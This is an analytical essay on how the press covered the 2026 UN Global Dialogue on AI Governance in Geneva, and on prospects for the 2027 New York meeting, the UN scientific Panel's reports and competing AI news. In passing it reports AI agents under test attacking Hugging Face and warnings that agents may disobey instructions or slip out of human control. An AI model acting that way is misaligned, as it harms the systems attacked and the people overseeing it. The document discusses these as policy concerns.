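Three of the seven rely heavily on the UN's own writing. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) is a reprint from the UN's news service. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) repeats a press release from ITU (2026) almost word for word, and Mediafax's *Semnal de alarmă la ONU*, from Romania, follows the same release closely.

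A small difference in wording helps separate these stories from the others. In the press release, Guterres says the question is whether we will govern AI together "or let it govern us", but in his speech he said "shape" instead of "govern". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), Geo News' *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future* (2026) and Boursorama's *Le chef de l'ONU appelle à une gouvernance mondiale "pensée et organisée" de l'IA* (2026) all use the wording from the speech.

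The speech was the main story for all three. Guterres said that people "cannot vibe-code the future of humanity", a reference to describing software in ordinary language and letting an AI write the code. The opening of the Geo News story closely matches an AFP photo caption, so it probably came from AFP and may have appeared in many other outlets.

Guterres also said his biggest concern was AI in military settings, and called autonomous weapons "killer robots" that international law must ban. The UN's news service put the phrase in a headline. This was one of the most dramatic lines of the day, but the General Assembly had excluded military AI from the Dialogue.

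Only one of the seven headlines mentions catastrophe, and that one came from the UN itself. The Panel's report had produced several such headlines less than a week earlier. In this small sample, the report's release drew more attention to AI risk than the meeting where the Panel presented it.

The latest of the seven stories, Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), appeared the day after the meeting ended. Its headline is a little odd, because it combines individual speakers' calls and attributes them to the conference, which adopted no text and so made no call of its own.

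The wrap-up also left out what may have been the gravest warning of the second day. In *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, Richardson reports that several leaders warned in the final plenary that top AI companies were moving towards AI that improves itself, with less human control. Her account isn't reliable on every detail, since it attributes the warning partly to the current President of Ireland, while the UN's list has only a former one, Mary Robinson. But if the warning was roughly as she describes it, it came when few reporters had any reason to still be listening.

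The seven stories come from a single search, so they can't show when coverage stopped. The later articles about the meeting, by Tanner and colleagues, CADE and others, were mostly for people who already follow AI policy. Nobody has published a daily count of stories, so there is no spike ratio to compare with those of the climate summits.

The press conference on the first day shows that reporters lacked a concrete outcome to report. The United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026), an automatic transcript, records questions from the Swiss news agency, the Chinese broadcaster CCTV and AFP. AFP's reporter asked whether the meeting would produce anything concrete, such as a joint statement. The other Co-Chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, mentioned the summary, the common understandings due in 2027 and a website where governments and organisations list their own AI initiatives.

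At an April briefing, López presented the Dialogue as a process meant to lead to tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The main written outcome was the 18-page summary published in September.

### Feature by feature

| Feature | Climate summit | Geneva Dialogue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About two weeks | Two days |
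| Delegates | Tens of thousands at recent summits | Over 3,000 |
| Reporters | Thousands at the largest summits | No figure in the UN's account |
| Leaders | Often dozens; about 150 in Paris in 2015 | Six |
| Binding treaty | UN climate convention and Paris Agreement | None |
| Text to negotiate | Decisions that need every government's consent | None |
| Deadline | Last scheduled day, though talks often overrun | None |
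| Winners and losers | Often clear from the final text | Hard to identify |
| Protests | Large marches at many summits | Not the main subject of any of the seven stories |
| Pledges to check | National emission targets | A promised fund, a few calls to companies, voluntary initiatives |

Climate summits probably make news mainly because governments are negotiating a text against a deadline. One delegation can hold up an agreement that nearly 200 governments want, so reporters can write one story when the talks are close to collapse and another when they are rescued. The UN deliberately left such negotiations out of the Dialogue. According to its FAQ, the Co-Chairs' summary lets every country take part equally, "without the constraints that formal negotiation would impose".

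Climate summits operate under a binding treaty, so governments fight over decisions that affect who pays whom and what countries have to report. Nothing said at the Dialogue in Geneva created an obligation. A treaty alone doesn't guarantee heavy coverage, though, since the biodiversity conferences have one and get much less than the climate summits.

A loser is also hard to identify when nobody has to give anything up. At climate summits, campaigners even give a mocking "Fossil of the Day" award to countries they accuse of blocking progress. Governments disagreed in Geneva too, but in separate prepared statements, so a reporter would have had to compare dozens of documents to find the disagreement.

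A longer meeting gives reporters time to find other stories when the negotiations are dull, as they did with the protest march in Belém. A two-day meeting leaves room for an opening story and a wrap-up, which is what Xinhua published. The number of reporters matters more than the number of delegates, because a newsroom that has paid for a two-week trip wants a story every day, while even a huge trade fair can fail to make the front page.

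Presidents and prime ministers bring reporters from their own countries, so six leaders can generate coverage in six countries. But a visit by the President of Estonia won't bring many reporters from the United States or India. Protesters give reporters pictures and a conflict that is easy to explain, but they have less reason to come when there is no decision to influence, and little reason to travel far for a two-day meeting.

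The Dialogue has its best chance of catching up with climate summits on pledges. An emission target has a number and a year, so every climate summit prompts stories about which countries are behind. In Geneva, Guterres said he would urge the General Assembly to create a Global Fund for AI to help poorer countries. Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, told reporters that the fund would be set up in the months before the next Dialogue, though she couldn't say how much money it would have. A reporter in New York can easily check whether it exists. Guterres also called for a child safety pledge from companies and for renewable power in every data centre by 2030, and journalists can follow up on both.

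The website López mentioned, the AI Dialogue Partnerships Hub, is less promising, although the UN counts more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives on it. She described the entries as things that governments and organisations are already doing, which makes it difficult for journalists to write stories about broken commitments.

Like the first Dialogue, the first climate summit, held in Berlin in 1995, was much smaller than recent climate summits. But governments agreed there to negotiate new commitments by 1997, which gave the next summits a goal and a deadline, and those talks led to the Kyoto Protocol. Tammsaar said that Geneva should spark "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the two-month conference in 1945 where governments signed the treaty that founded the UN.

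### Will New York be more newsworthy?

The second Dialogue's Co-Chairs have to seek common understandings, so they should at least have a better answer to AFP's question. López told reporters that member states would decide on these understandings, which could expose disagreements that were easy to miss in Geneva.

Human rights are the most likely subject for such a dispute. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, compared the statements governments made in Geneva. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large alliance of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did those of Japan and Türkiye. A government that left these terms out may not oppose them, but any opposition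 would soon become clear if a negotiator tried to include them in a common text.

A dispute could also produce a text so weak that nobody objects to it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes it harder to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept. Few editors will give much space to a statement that AI should be safe and benefit everyone.

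The two-day limit is a bigger problem. If all 163 delegations in Geneva had spoken for three minutes each, the speaking limit at the 2025 launch meeting, their speeches would have taken more than eight hours. The two main government segments were allotted three and a half hours in total. That schedule leaves no time to negotiate a text line by line. Tammsaar told reporters in July that "we can't do everything in two days".

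Most of the bargaining will therefore have to happen earlier. The Center on International Cooperation also expects the months between the two meetings to decide whether governments find common ground. Diplomats usually negotiate in closed rooms, over drafts that few people outside the UN read. If they finish in April, the Dialogue can present a completed text, and reporters will hear about the argument only if a delegation complains in public or somebody leaks a draft. That is quite possible, since specialist websites followed the drafts of resolution 79/325 closely in 2025, but those websites have few general readers.

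Failure wouldn't necessarily make news either. If a Dialogue ended without common understandings, they might just be late, since governments could continue talking until the review in September 2027. That would be a less visible failure than a climate summit ending without agreement.

Holding the Dialogue alongside the STI Forum could help or hurt its press coverage. The forum is not mainly about AI, so technology reporters who came to Geneva for AI for Good have less reason to travel to it. But there won't be a much larger AI event nearby, so the Dialogue could easily be the most interesting thing at the UN that week, which it may not have been in Geneva.

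The New York meeting could also get more coverage for reasons unrelated to the common understandings. By late September 2026, leading researchers and technology executives were publicly disagreeing about whether AI development should slow down. If they are still arguing in May, editors may send reporters to the Dialogue regardless of its agenda. A rise in coverage would then be weak evidence that negotiations make the meeting more newsworthy.

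The common understandings make New York only slightly more promising than Geneva. Suppose there is a 40% chance that governments are still openly divided when the meeting starts, and, if they are, a 50% chance that general newspapers in several countries follow the dispute for more than a day. The chance of both is then 20%. These numbers are guesses, and the first could change quickly. A leaked draft in March, or the leader of a large economy on the list of speakers, would justify raising the estimate.

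### More than a yearly meeting?

Some people wanted the Dialogue to do more before it had met. A week before the Geneva meeting, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) predicted in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Tech Policy Press) that a diplomat there would declare that AI must benefit all of humanity. Xinhua's headline on the opening day was "UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all".

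They asked for a short list of work programmes, with named people in charge and a regular cycle of reports. One of their models is the Universal Periodic Review, in which each government takes a turn answering questions from others about its human rights record. They also proposed a permanent group on catastrophic risk, with members from every region and the power to commission independent technical assessments.

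Some of these ideas would also suit the press, though they were meant to improve governance rather than attract publicity. Reviewing one country at a time creates a national news story with a known date, and the review could embarrass the country. A permanent group on catastrophic risk could publish assessments entirely about AI risk, as the Panel did with its brief on loss of control. More meetings without such content would probably add little coverage, because reporters in Geneva already had plenty of speeches to report.

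A review also needs a standard to measure countries against, such as the treaties used for human rights. For AI, governments could use the ethics recommendation that UNESCO's members adopted in 2021, but it predates ChatGPT and is not binding. The common understandings might eventually provide a more specific standard, which is a reason to care about them even if the New York meeting gets little coverage.

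There is some demand for work between the meetings. According to Mediafax, more than 500 of the roughly 1,500 written submissions before Geneva included a request for the Dialogue to continue after July. The Global Network Initiative reports that participants at its event after the Dialogue wanted more openness about how the agenda is set, and commitments they could pursue before New York, including red lines for AI and a principle that people must be able to control it. The UN's FAQ lists no permanent group on catastrophic risk among the results of the first Dialogue.

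The post on EJIL: Talk! argues that the conversation itself has more value. Until now, governments have mostly worked on AI rules at home or in small groups such as the G7. The Dialogue gives them a place to compare those rules, argue about them and, where it makes sense, make them work together. One participant in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise similarly compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra conductor.

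Officials who spend two days comparing testing rules may prevent a great deal of confusion later. That is a reasonable defence of the Dialogue, but such meetings may still give reporters nothing to write about. Open conflict would attract more coverage, but it could also make governments more guarded and the conversation less useful. The UN chose a format without negotiations partly for this reason.

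The post warns that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues" and considers which commitments governments could make. It rules out human rights and basic principles of governance because countries disagree too much about them. Its best candidate is universal access to AI technology, along with each country's ability to set conditions for its use. A deal on access could make news in May 2027, especially if it came with money, but the headlines would be about sharing AI rather than its dangers.

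## Would the attention go to AI risk or to development?

Reporters could come to the Dialogue and still write little about AI risk. The General Assembly tied the meeting to the UN's development goals and to closing digital divides, and safety is only one of the meeting's seven themes. In Geneva, unequal access to AI and the protection of children got plenty of attention, while loss of control and catastrophic misuse got much less. The Co-Chairs did not include either of those risks among the four areas where they saw views converging.

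### What people asked for before Geneva

The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions in the first half of 2026. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop, use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to the UN press release that IT-Online repeated.

This is weaker evidence of demand for attention to AI risk than it seems. The United Nations questionnaire let each respondent choose up to four of the seven themes, so an organisation could choose safety without caring about it most. The theme was also called "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which is broad enough to cover more than AI risk. CCIA (2026), a submission from a technology trade association, suggested merging the themes into three and put human rights and transparency under "AI Safety".

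Some respondents did have serious harm in mind. The Global Digital Justice Forum chose safety, citing the rapidly growing evidence of harm in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Others thought the subject had already received too much attention. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) wanted the Dialogue to move beyond the "narrow focus" on AI safety at earlier summits and discuss harms that many countries, especially in the Global South, already experience.

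The governments' ranking matters most for 2027, because governments have to agree on the common understandings. Interest in AI's benefits extends beyond poor countries. The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) began its list of priorities for Geneva with expanding the opportunities AI offers.

### The four discussions

The organisers grouped the seven themes into four discussions, which the United Nations calls thematic clusters. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* describes what speakers raised in each.

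| Discussion | Themes it combined | What speakers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | Jobs, health, local languages, energy use |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity-building; open-source software, data and models | Internet access, education, financing, help with testing AI |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safety; interoperability of rules | Evidence, human oversight, shared standards |
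| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Privacy, discrimination, unsafe AI companions, children |

AI's implications had their own discussion, but one discussion covered both safety and interoperability, which means making different countries' rules and tests work together. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of that combined discussion, shows that interoperability took up most of it. A UN official opened the session by comparing AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work with an adapter.

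Much of what followed was useful but technical, the kind of detail that regulators need but few newspaper readers do. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said his firm had struggled to match rules automatically because "transparency" means different things in different rules. Under an international standard, he said, it means that a model must be explainable, while under the European Union's AI Act it means that a company must keep evidence such as system logs.

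Two speakers made severe risks from advanced AI their main subject. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report warned that AI could make it easier to carry out biological weapons attacks, and called keeping powerful AI agents under human control an "urgent and persistent problem". Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, warned that agents could cause severe harm before a person had time to intervene. Judging by their length, the two statements together probably took less than ten minutes of a session that lasted almost three hours.

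Others mentioned the subject briefly. France's delegate referred to AI models that developers had withdrawn because they were too dangerous to release. The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, repeated the Panel's warning that nothing guarantees AI agents will follow instructions, and applied it to decisions about holding parcels at customs.

The word "catastrophic" appears only twice in the transcript. The lead writer used it to describe where poor risk management could lead. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights organisation, used it when arguing that people instinctively turn to catastrophic risk when "the most widely distributed harm is already here". He meant deepfakes and the doubt they create about what is real.

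The two people chairing the session closed it by making a total of 15 points to inform the Co-Chairs' summary. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, although in one point they did call for rules that can respond to increasingly autonomous AI. A reporter who relied on these closing remarks would not have learned that anyone had raised either danger.

Capacity-building was more visible that afternoon. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the closing sessions, records the launch of an expanded website where governments can find UN training, fellowships and other help with AI. The website lists more than 1,000 projects.

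### What the Co-Chairs wrote down

The Co-Chairs' summary identifies four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI can help development, but countries have to weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they call for sustained investment and cooperation.
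- Governments and companies must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, in particular the protection of children from AI-related harms.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a place to work on it together.

Harms to children are the only specific harms in this list. The Center on International Cooperation also says child protection was the theme that stood out in the summary.

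No government wants to argue against protecting children, and the harms are already happening. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's notes on the second day (2026), UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, found that children's exposure to AI-related risks doubled between 2022 and 2025. The notes don't explain how UNICEF measured this, but reporters can put a number like that in a headline. The Panel's report gave no comparable number for loss of control.

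In his opening speech, Guterres listed safety as the first of four priorities, according to the text in the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify their risks, but spent most of the safety passage on children. He used "red lines" to mean protecting human rights and leaving high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing to people. The United Nations included his words about children among the clips it offered broadcasters.

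Child safety is part of AI risk, since the harms come from misuse and malfunction. But someone who read only about these harms would learn little about the Panel's warnings on autonomous agents.

According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Co-Chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Some of the disagreement appeared in the safety discussion. Bangladesh wanted binding legal obligations, and a senior official from the European Union's data protection authority wanted the same basic safety rules everywhere, as in aviation. Australia argued that a single approach for every country would not work. Pakistan and Brazil worried that a few powerful countries would write the rules for everyone else.

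### Is the agenda too broad?

One argument for a narrower agenda is that a two-day meeting with seven themes can't give any of them much attention. The gravest risks lose out because they are uncertain and have no obvious victims yet, but waiting to address them could be a serious mistake if the damage is permanent. In its submission, CFG, a European think tank, argued that giving AI systems more autonomy today shapes how organisations work and limits what people can reverse later, and it asked the Dialogue to commission a paper on this problem. Another argument is that development already has many UN meetings of its own, including the forum that the next Dialogue will be held alongside.

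Countries that don't build advanced AI would also suffer if it went badly wrong. Concordia AI said in Geneva that the failure of an autonomous system in one country could disrupt supply chains or public safety in another. On this view, loss of control concerns every government, including those most interested in development.

Supporters of a broad agenda reply that many governments would have little reason to come without it. Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister who co-chaired the safety discussion, said that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. They might have seen a UN meeting on only the most advanced systems as another conversation among the countries that build AI. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the first Co-Chairs designed the discussions partly to keep all member states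 involved. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other routes for cooperation are shrinking.

They can also argue that development and AI risk overlap. Pakistan's delegate said that "a nation cannot trust what it cannot assess" and asked for help in testing AI systems. Aneja told another session that the lack of capacity for oversight is one of the least discussed divides between countries. A testing laboratory in Nairobi or Dhaka would count as capacity-building, and it could also find dangerous behaviour that a developer had missed, particularly in languages the developer had not tested.

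Many of the harms in the broader agenda also affect people now, and it would be strange for a UN meeting on AI to ignore them. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, or someone refused a loan by a faulty system, deserves a minister's time more than a forecast does, at least in the view of WITNESS and the Global Digital Rights Coalition.

The argument for breadth is convincing for a universal meeting as a whole, but it doesn't explain why the closing points of the safety session left out the most severe risks. The Co-Chairs could keep all seven themes and still give loss of control its own hour, in which Panel members speak and governments respond. That would take little away from development and give reporters a clear reason to attend that session.

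### The missing subject of war

The exclusion of military AI also limits how much attention the Dialogue can draw to AI risk. Guterres told the delegates that the Dialogue "is about civilian AI", but added that "AI does not respect that line", because the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield. No session in Geneva could take up his call for a ban on autonomous weapons, so a reporter following that story had to go to a different UN process.

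Although defence is outside the Panel's scope, South Africa mentioned the spread of AI into defence and national security, and Pakistan asked for human oversight in both the civilian and security domains. CFG's submission also raised defence, as an area where people are handing autonomy to AI systems. Handing over autonomy is directly relevant to loss of control, so excluding defence prevents the Panel from examining what may be some of the most important cases.

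EJIL: Talk! found that the statements in Geneva contained very little about which forum should prevent AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. Governments are discussing autonomous weapons in other forums, but an arms race to build the most capable AI goes beyond weapons, and the Dialogue can address only its civilian side.

There are good reasons for the exclusion. Military powers might have opposed a Dialogue with a say over their armed forces, and arguments about weapons could easily have taken over a two-day meeting. Such arguments would have brought more coverage, though much of it would have been about current wars.

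### What each agenda would give reporters in May 2027

The new Co-Chairs have not yet settled the themes for New York. Their choice will affect what reporters can write about, even if the number of reporters stays the same.

| Main subject | Possible news story | Attention to AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Access and capacity-building | How much money the Global Fund for AI has, and who paid | Little |
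| Child safety | Which companies have accepted the pledge | Strong for misuse and malfunction, weak for catastrophe |
| Human rights | Governments arguing over a text | Moderate |
| Interoperability | A shared system for reporting AI incidents | Little at first, possibly more later |
| Loss of control and catastrophic misuse | The Panel's warnings and governments' answers | Strong |

Access is the easiest subject to turn into a story about money. In its submission, the Global South Alliance asked for a way to track financing (GSA, 2026), which would let reporters compare promises with payments each year. Such stories could help poorer countries get what they were promised, but would do little to inform the public about AI's dangers.

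Child safety may be the best compromise between what governments can accept and what the press will cover. Guterres's pledge would require companies to do three things for any system that children can reach: test it specifically for children under independent oversight, prevent it from making sexual images of children, and ensure that it connects a child in distress to human help. A reporter could ask each large AI company whether it has signed and then check whether it does these things. Agreement is also realistic because, according to Tanner and colleagues, the G7 made similar commitments in the summer of 2026.

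A rights agenda would be less predictable. In a joint submission, an Indian research centre and the Global Network Initiative asked for concrete commitments from governments and companies and a way to hold them to account (CCG and GNI, 2026). Broken commitments attract press coverage, but governments spoke so differently about human rights in Geneva that they may not agree on any commitments.

Interoperability could eventually draw a good deal of attention to AI risk, even though it sounds like the dullest choice. Bogantes Zamora wanted compatible incident reporting to advance before the 2027 Dialogue. An adviser from the United Arab Emirates pointed out that nothing now guarantees that regulators in one country will learn of a failure in another. If governments pooled their reports, the UN could publish a yearly count of serious AI incidents, a number like the one that made the biodiversity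 assessment famous. Such a count is very unlikely to exist by May, and it would need careful explanation because it would rise as more countries reported, even if AI became no more dangerous.

An agenda led by loss of control would draw the most attention to the gravest risks, but it is the least likely of the five. The governments' ranking and the Dialogue's place beside a development forum both favour access. Any common understandings that governments agree on will almost certainly include capacity-building. There is perhaps a 75% chance that they will include child protection, and perhaps a 25% chance that they will explicitly mention loss of control. These are guesses based on one Dialogue, and the debate over advanced AI in late 2026 could make the 25% too low.

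The Panel will present its next report in New York whatever the themes are, so AI risk should have at least one slot on the programme. How the Co-Chairs divide the discussions will be an early sign of whether it gets more than that. If safety again shares a session with interoperability, most of the discussion in that session will probably be about standards.

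## Can a yearly UN report compete with incidents, company news and other summits?

In the summer of 2026, most of the biggest stories about AI risk came from companies and national governments. The Dialogue ended on 7 July, and four days later AI agents that OpenAI was testing began attacking Hugging Face. A yearly report is too slow to compete with events like this. The Panel did better in September, when it published a brief about the attack.

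### Ninety days of AI news

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the Panel's report | Part of the UN's yearly cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Panel's preliminary report | 0 | Yes |
| 6–7 July | First Dialogue | 5–6 | Yes |
| 11–13 July | Attack on Hugging Face | 10–12 | No |
| 16 July | First disclosure of the attack | 15 | No |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | 27 | No |
| 8 September | Co-Chairs' summary | 69 | Yes |
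| 12 September | Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" | 73 | No |
| 21 September | Panel's first thematic brief | 82 | Yes, but with no fixed date |
| 23 September | Altman and Amodei brief the UN Security Council | 84 | No |
| 25 September | US–China announcement on AI | 86 | No |
| 29 September | White House accord | 90 | No |

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Sam Altman runs OpenAI. The letter and Amodei's essay were about how fast companies should develop the most advanced ("frontier") AI. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and further talks on the technology. The White House accord is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies.

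The UN's cycle produced nothing for reporters to cover in the 63 days after the Dialogue closed, and the attack, its disclosure and the letter all happened in that period. The timing was partly bad luck. If the attack and its disclosure had come ten days earlier, the news would have broken on the Dialogue's opening day, and reporters in Geneva could have asked 163 delegations about it.

Company news was already taking up space in coverage of the Dialogue before it began. A Hindustan Times article previewing the meeting reported that two Anthropic models had gone offline in June after a US government directive over cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had previewed its GPT-5.6 models. This news made a UN meeting seem timely, but the article did not mention the Panel.

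A report by 40 scientists would struggle to compete with the other events in any month. Amodei's title is a demand, and the Panel is not allowed to make demands. The announcement of 25 September came from the two countries that develop almost all leading AI models, and a president and the heads of large companies signed the accord of 29 September.

### Did the other stories mention the Panel?

Nobody appears to have counted how many reports on these events mentioned the Panel. Someone could do so by searching a news archive for the first week's stories on the attack, the letter, the essay, the Security Council briefing, the US–China announcement and the accord, and counting those that name the Panel.

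Writers covering AI meetings can easily leave the Panel out. TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* covers a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, where Guterres called for a global framework for risk assessment and independent evaluation. The article doesn't mention that the UN already has a scientific panel that assesses AI risks. The Hindustan Times preview doesn't mention the Panel either. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a commentary on the Security Council briefing, names the Panel and both its Co-Chairs. Three articles are far too few to estimate how often coverage mentions the Panel.

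A reasonable guess is that fewer than 5% of stories about the letter, the essay, the US–China announcement and the accord mentioned the Panel, since it had no part in any of the four. The share was probably higher for the Security Council briefing, where Bengio spoke. Stories about the attack had little reason to cite the Panel before 21 September, although it had warned in its July report that AI agents might violate their instructions. Reporters don't often add a scientific report to a breaking story unprompted. For example, most US television segments on extreme weather left out the IPCC's August 2021 report, even days after its release.

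### The Security Council

The briefing of 23 September shows that the UN can draw attention to AI risk outside its yearly cycle. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic took part, two companies that were not on the UN's list of featured attendees in Geneva. According to IPS Journal, the Council met to discuss existential risks from AI, and Bengio was the only briefer from outside the industry.

In the commentary, a former OECD official objected that the meeting was too narrow, because the Council's mandate for peace and security left out inequality, jobs and young people's mental health, and that nobody from civil society spoke. In Geneva the problem was almost the opposite, because development and child protection got far more time than loss of control. Although the Council's narrow mandate is a weakness for AI policy as a whole, it helps focus attention on the gravest risks. It also allows the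 Council to discuss military AI, which the Dialogue can't.

But the Council can't replace the Dialogue as a regular event. It has no yearly meeting on AI, and many members said it should not intrude on the work of other UN bodies. Famous executives may also be less willing to come when their industry is not in crisis.

The Panel could still benefit if the Council invites a Co-Chair whenever it discusses AI, because that would give the Panel a much more prominent forum than resolution 79/325 did. The commentary also mentions a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for mandatory pre-release risk assessments for AI models, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. The Council did not take this up. Reporters could ask governments about it at the Dialogue in May 2027, which would bring an existing dispute into that meeting.

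### How fast does the report age?

Maria Ressa acknowledged the problem at the launch, describing "a field that changes faster than any of us can write about" (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

The July report's doubling time of four to seven months is for the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. If d is the number of months it takes to double, then after t months the length has grown by a factor of

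2^(t/d)

The next Dialogue opens ten months after the report's release. If the amount of programming an AI system can complete doubles every seven months, it would grow by a factor of 2^(10/7), or about 2.7, in that time. If it doubles every four months, the factor would be 2^(10/4), or about 5.7. So if an AI system in July could complete one working day's worth of programming, its successor the following May could complete roughly three to six days' worth.

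A chart in the report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a more precise doubling time of 4.6 months since October 2024.

| Time since the measurement | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 days (from the report to the first brief) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 months | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 6.1 | 8.0 |

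The last row may be the most realistic, because the report's figures will be about a year old when the second Dialogue opens. Ressa said they only go up to May 2026.

Estimates of the speed can also go out of date. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, which covers a different report from February 2026, gives a doubling time of seven months. Five months later, the Panel gave a range in which seven months was the slowest estimate.

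This calculation assumes that the trend will continue, which is not guaranteed, and it covers only certain software tasks. An AI system that can handle tasks five times as long is not necessarily five times as dangerous. Test scores, unlike task lengths, also have a maximum. According to the report, the best models score about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, up from 36% in 2023. That score can hardly rise further, so the next report will need a harder test to show progress.

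Many of the Panel's findings will stay current longer than its statistics. The United States will probably still have most of the world's AI computing power in May 2027, and developers will probably still design most of the safety tests for their own models. If AI keeps improving quickly, the Panel's warning that safeguards are falling behind could become more relevant over time.

The ageing of the report's figures also does little harm to coverage in launch week, because interest in a scientific report usually drops within days, while the figures are still fairly fresh. It does more harm later, because a reporter who wants a figure in February will probably skip one from the previous May. That makes it harder for the report to raise the baseline of attention.

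A yearly report still suits AI much better than the IPCC's schedule of roughly six years would. Even with a doubling time of seven months, growth over six years would be more than 1,200-fold. That is too far ahead to extrapolate reliably, but a six-year-old report on AI's abilities would be mostly out of date.

### Can thematic briefs close the gap?

The Panel acknowledged in July that its report would go out of date, writing that "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision." It promised updates during the year, with briefs on developments as they arise.

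Some people wanted a faster schedule from the start. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a submission on the zero draft, proposed that each of the Panel's working groups produce a semi-annual report and an update six months later, both of which would feed into the annual report. The groups could also publish special reports on timely subjects. Each group's work would appear as a preliminary draft as soon as the group approved it. With updates every six months, the figure for task lengths would be off by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 just before each update, compared with 3.3 to 8.0 with yearly updates.

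The Panel used a similar shortcut for its unedited September brief, which still came out 67 days after the attack was first disclosed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had published its investigation almost four weeks earlier, on 26 August. Reporters covering the first days of an incident therefore have to rely on other sources.

The brief got attention in several countries anyway. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) appeared the same day and closely followed the Panel's press release. It repeated the Panel's point that a local failure could spread across borders, which could make AI safety a matter of collective security. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi* told Italian readers that governments should act before agents become hard or impossible to control. It mentioned neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face,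 so at least one outlet considered the Panel's warning newsworthy without the incident.

But a brief about one incident doesn't update the rest of the July report. If the faster rate is right, the Panel would have to publish a new figure for task lengths every four months to keep it within a factor of two of the current value. A few pages with updated versions of the main charts would be enough, rather than another 58-page report, and would give reporters a current number from an independent source.

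Briefs also lack the main advantage of a scheduled event, which is that editors can plan for it. The September brief partly avoided this problem by coming out during high-level week, and the Hindustan Times opened its story on it with Altman's upcoming appearance before the Security Council. Briefs will probably get the most coverage when the Panel releases them just before a meeting that reporters already plan to attend.

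There is perhaps a 60% chance that the Panel will publish at least two more briefs before the Dialogue opens on 3 May 2027. This is a guess, because the same 40 members also have to write the annual report by then. They may well prioritize that report, since the Panel has promised that it will be the "first comprehensive report" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

### Do other reports and summits help?

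The closest rival to the Panel's report is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. It began at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared review of the science. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full control over the content.

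The Safety Report focuses on the abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. Coverage of it is therefore much more likely to be about AI risk than coverage of the Panel's report, which also discusses farming and languages. The Safety Report also has shorter "key updates". The encyclopedia article *International AI Safety Report* dates the first full report to 29 January 2025 and the first update to 15 October 2025. Unlike the Safety Report, however, the Panel has a mandate from the whole UN membership.

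The two reports help each other more than they compete. The Panel cites the Safety Report for several findings besides the evidence dilemma. Both Geneva speakers who concentrated on severe risks had links to the Safety Report. One was its lead writer. The other was from Concordia AI, and Kwan Yee Ng of the same organisation is named in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Without people linked to the Safety Report, the Dialogue's safety discussion might have contained almost nothing on biological weapons or loss of control.

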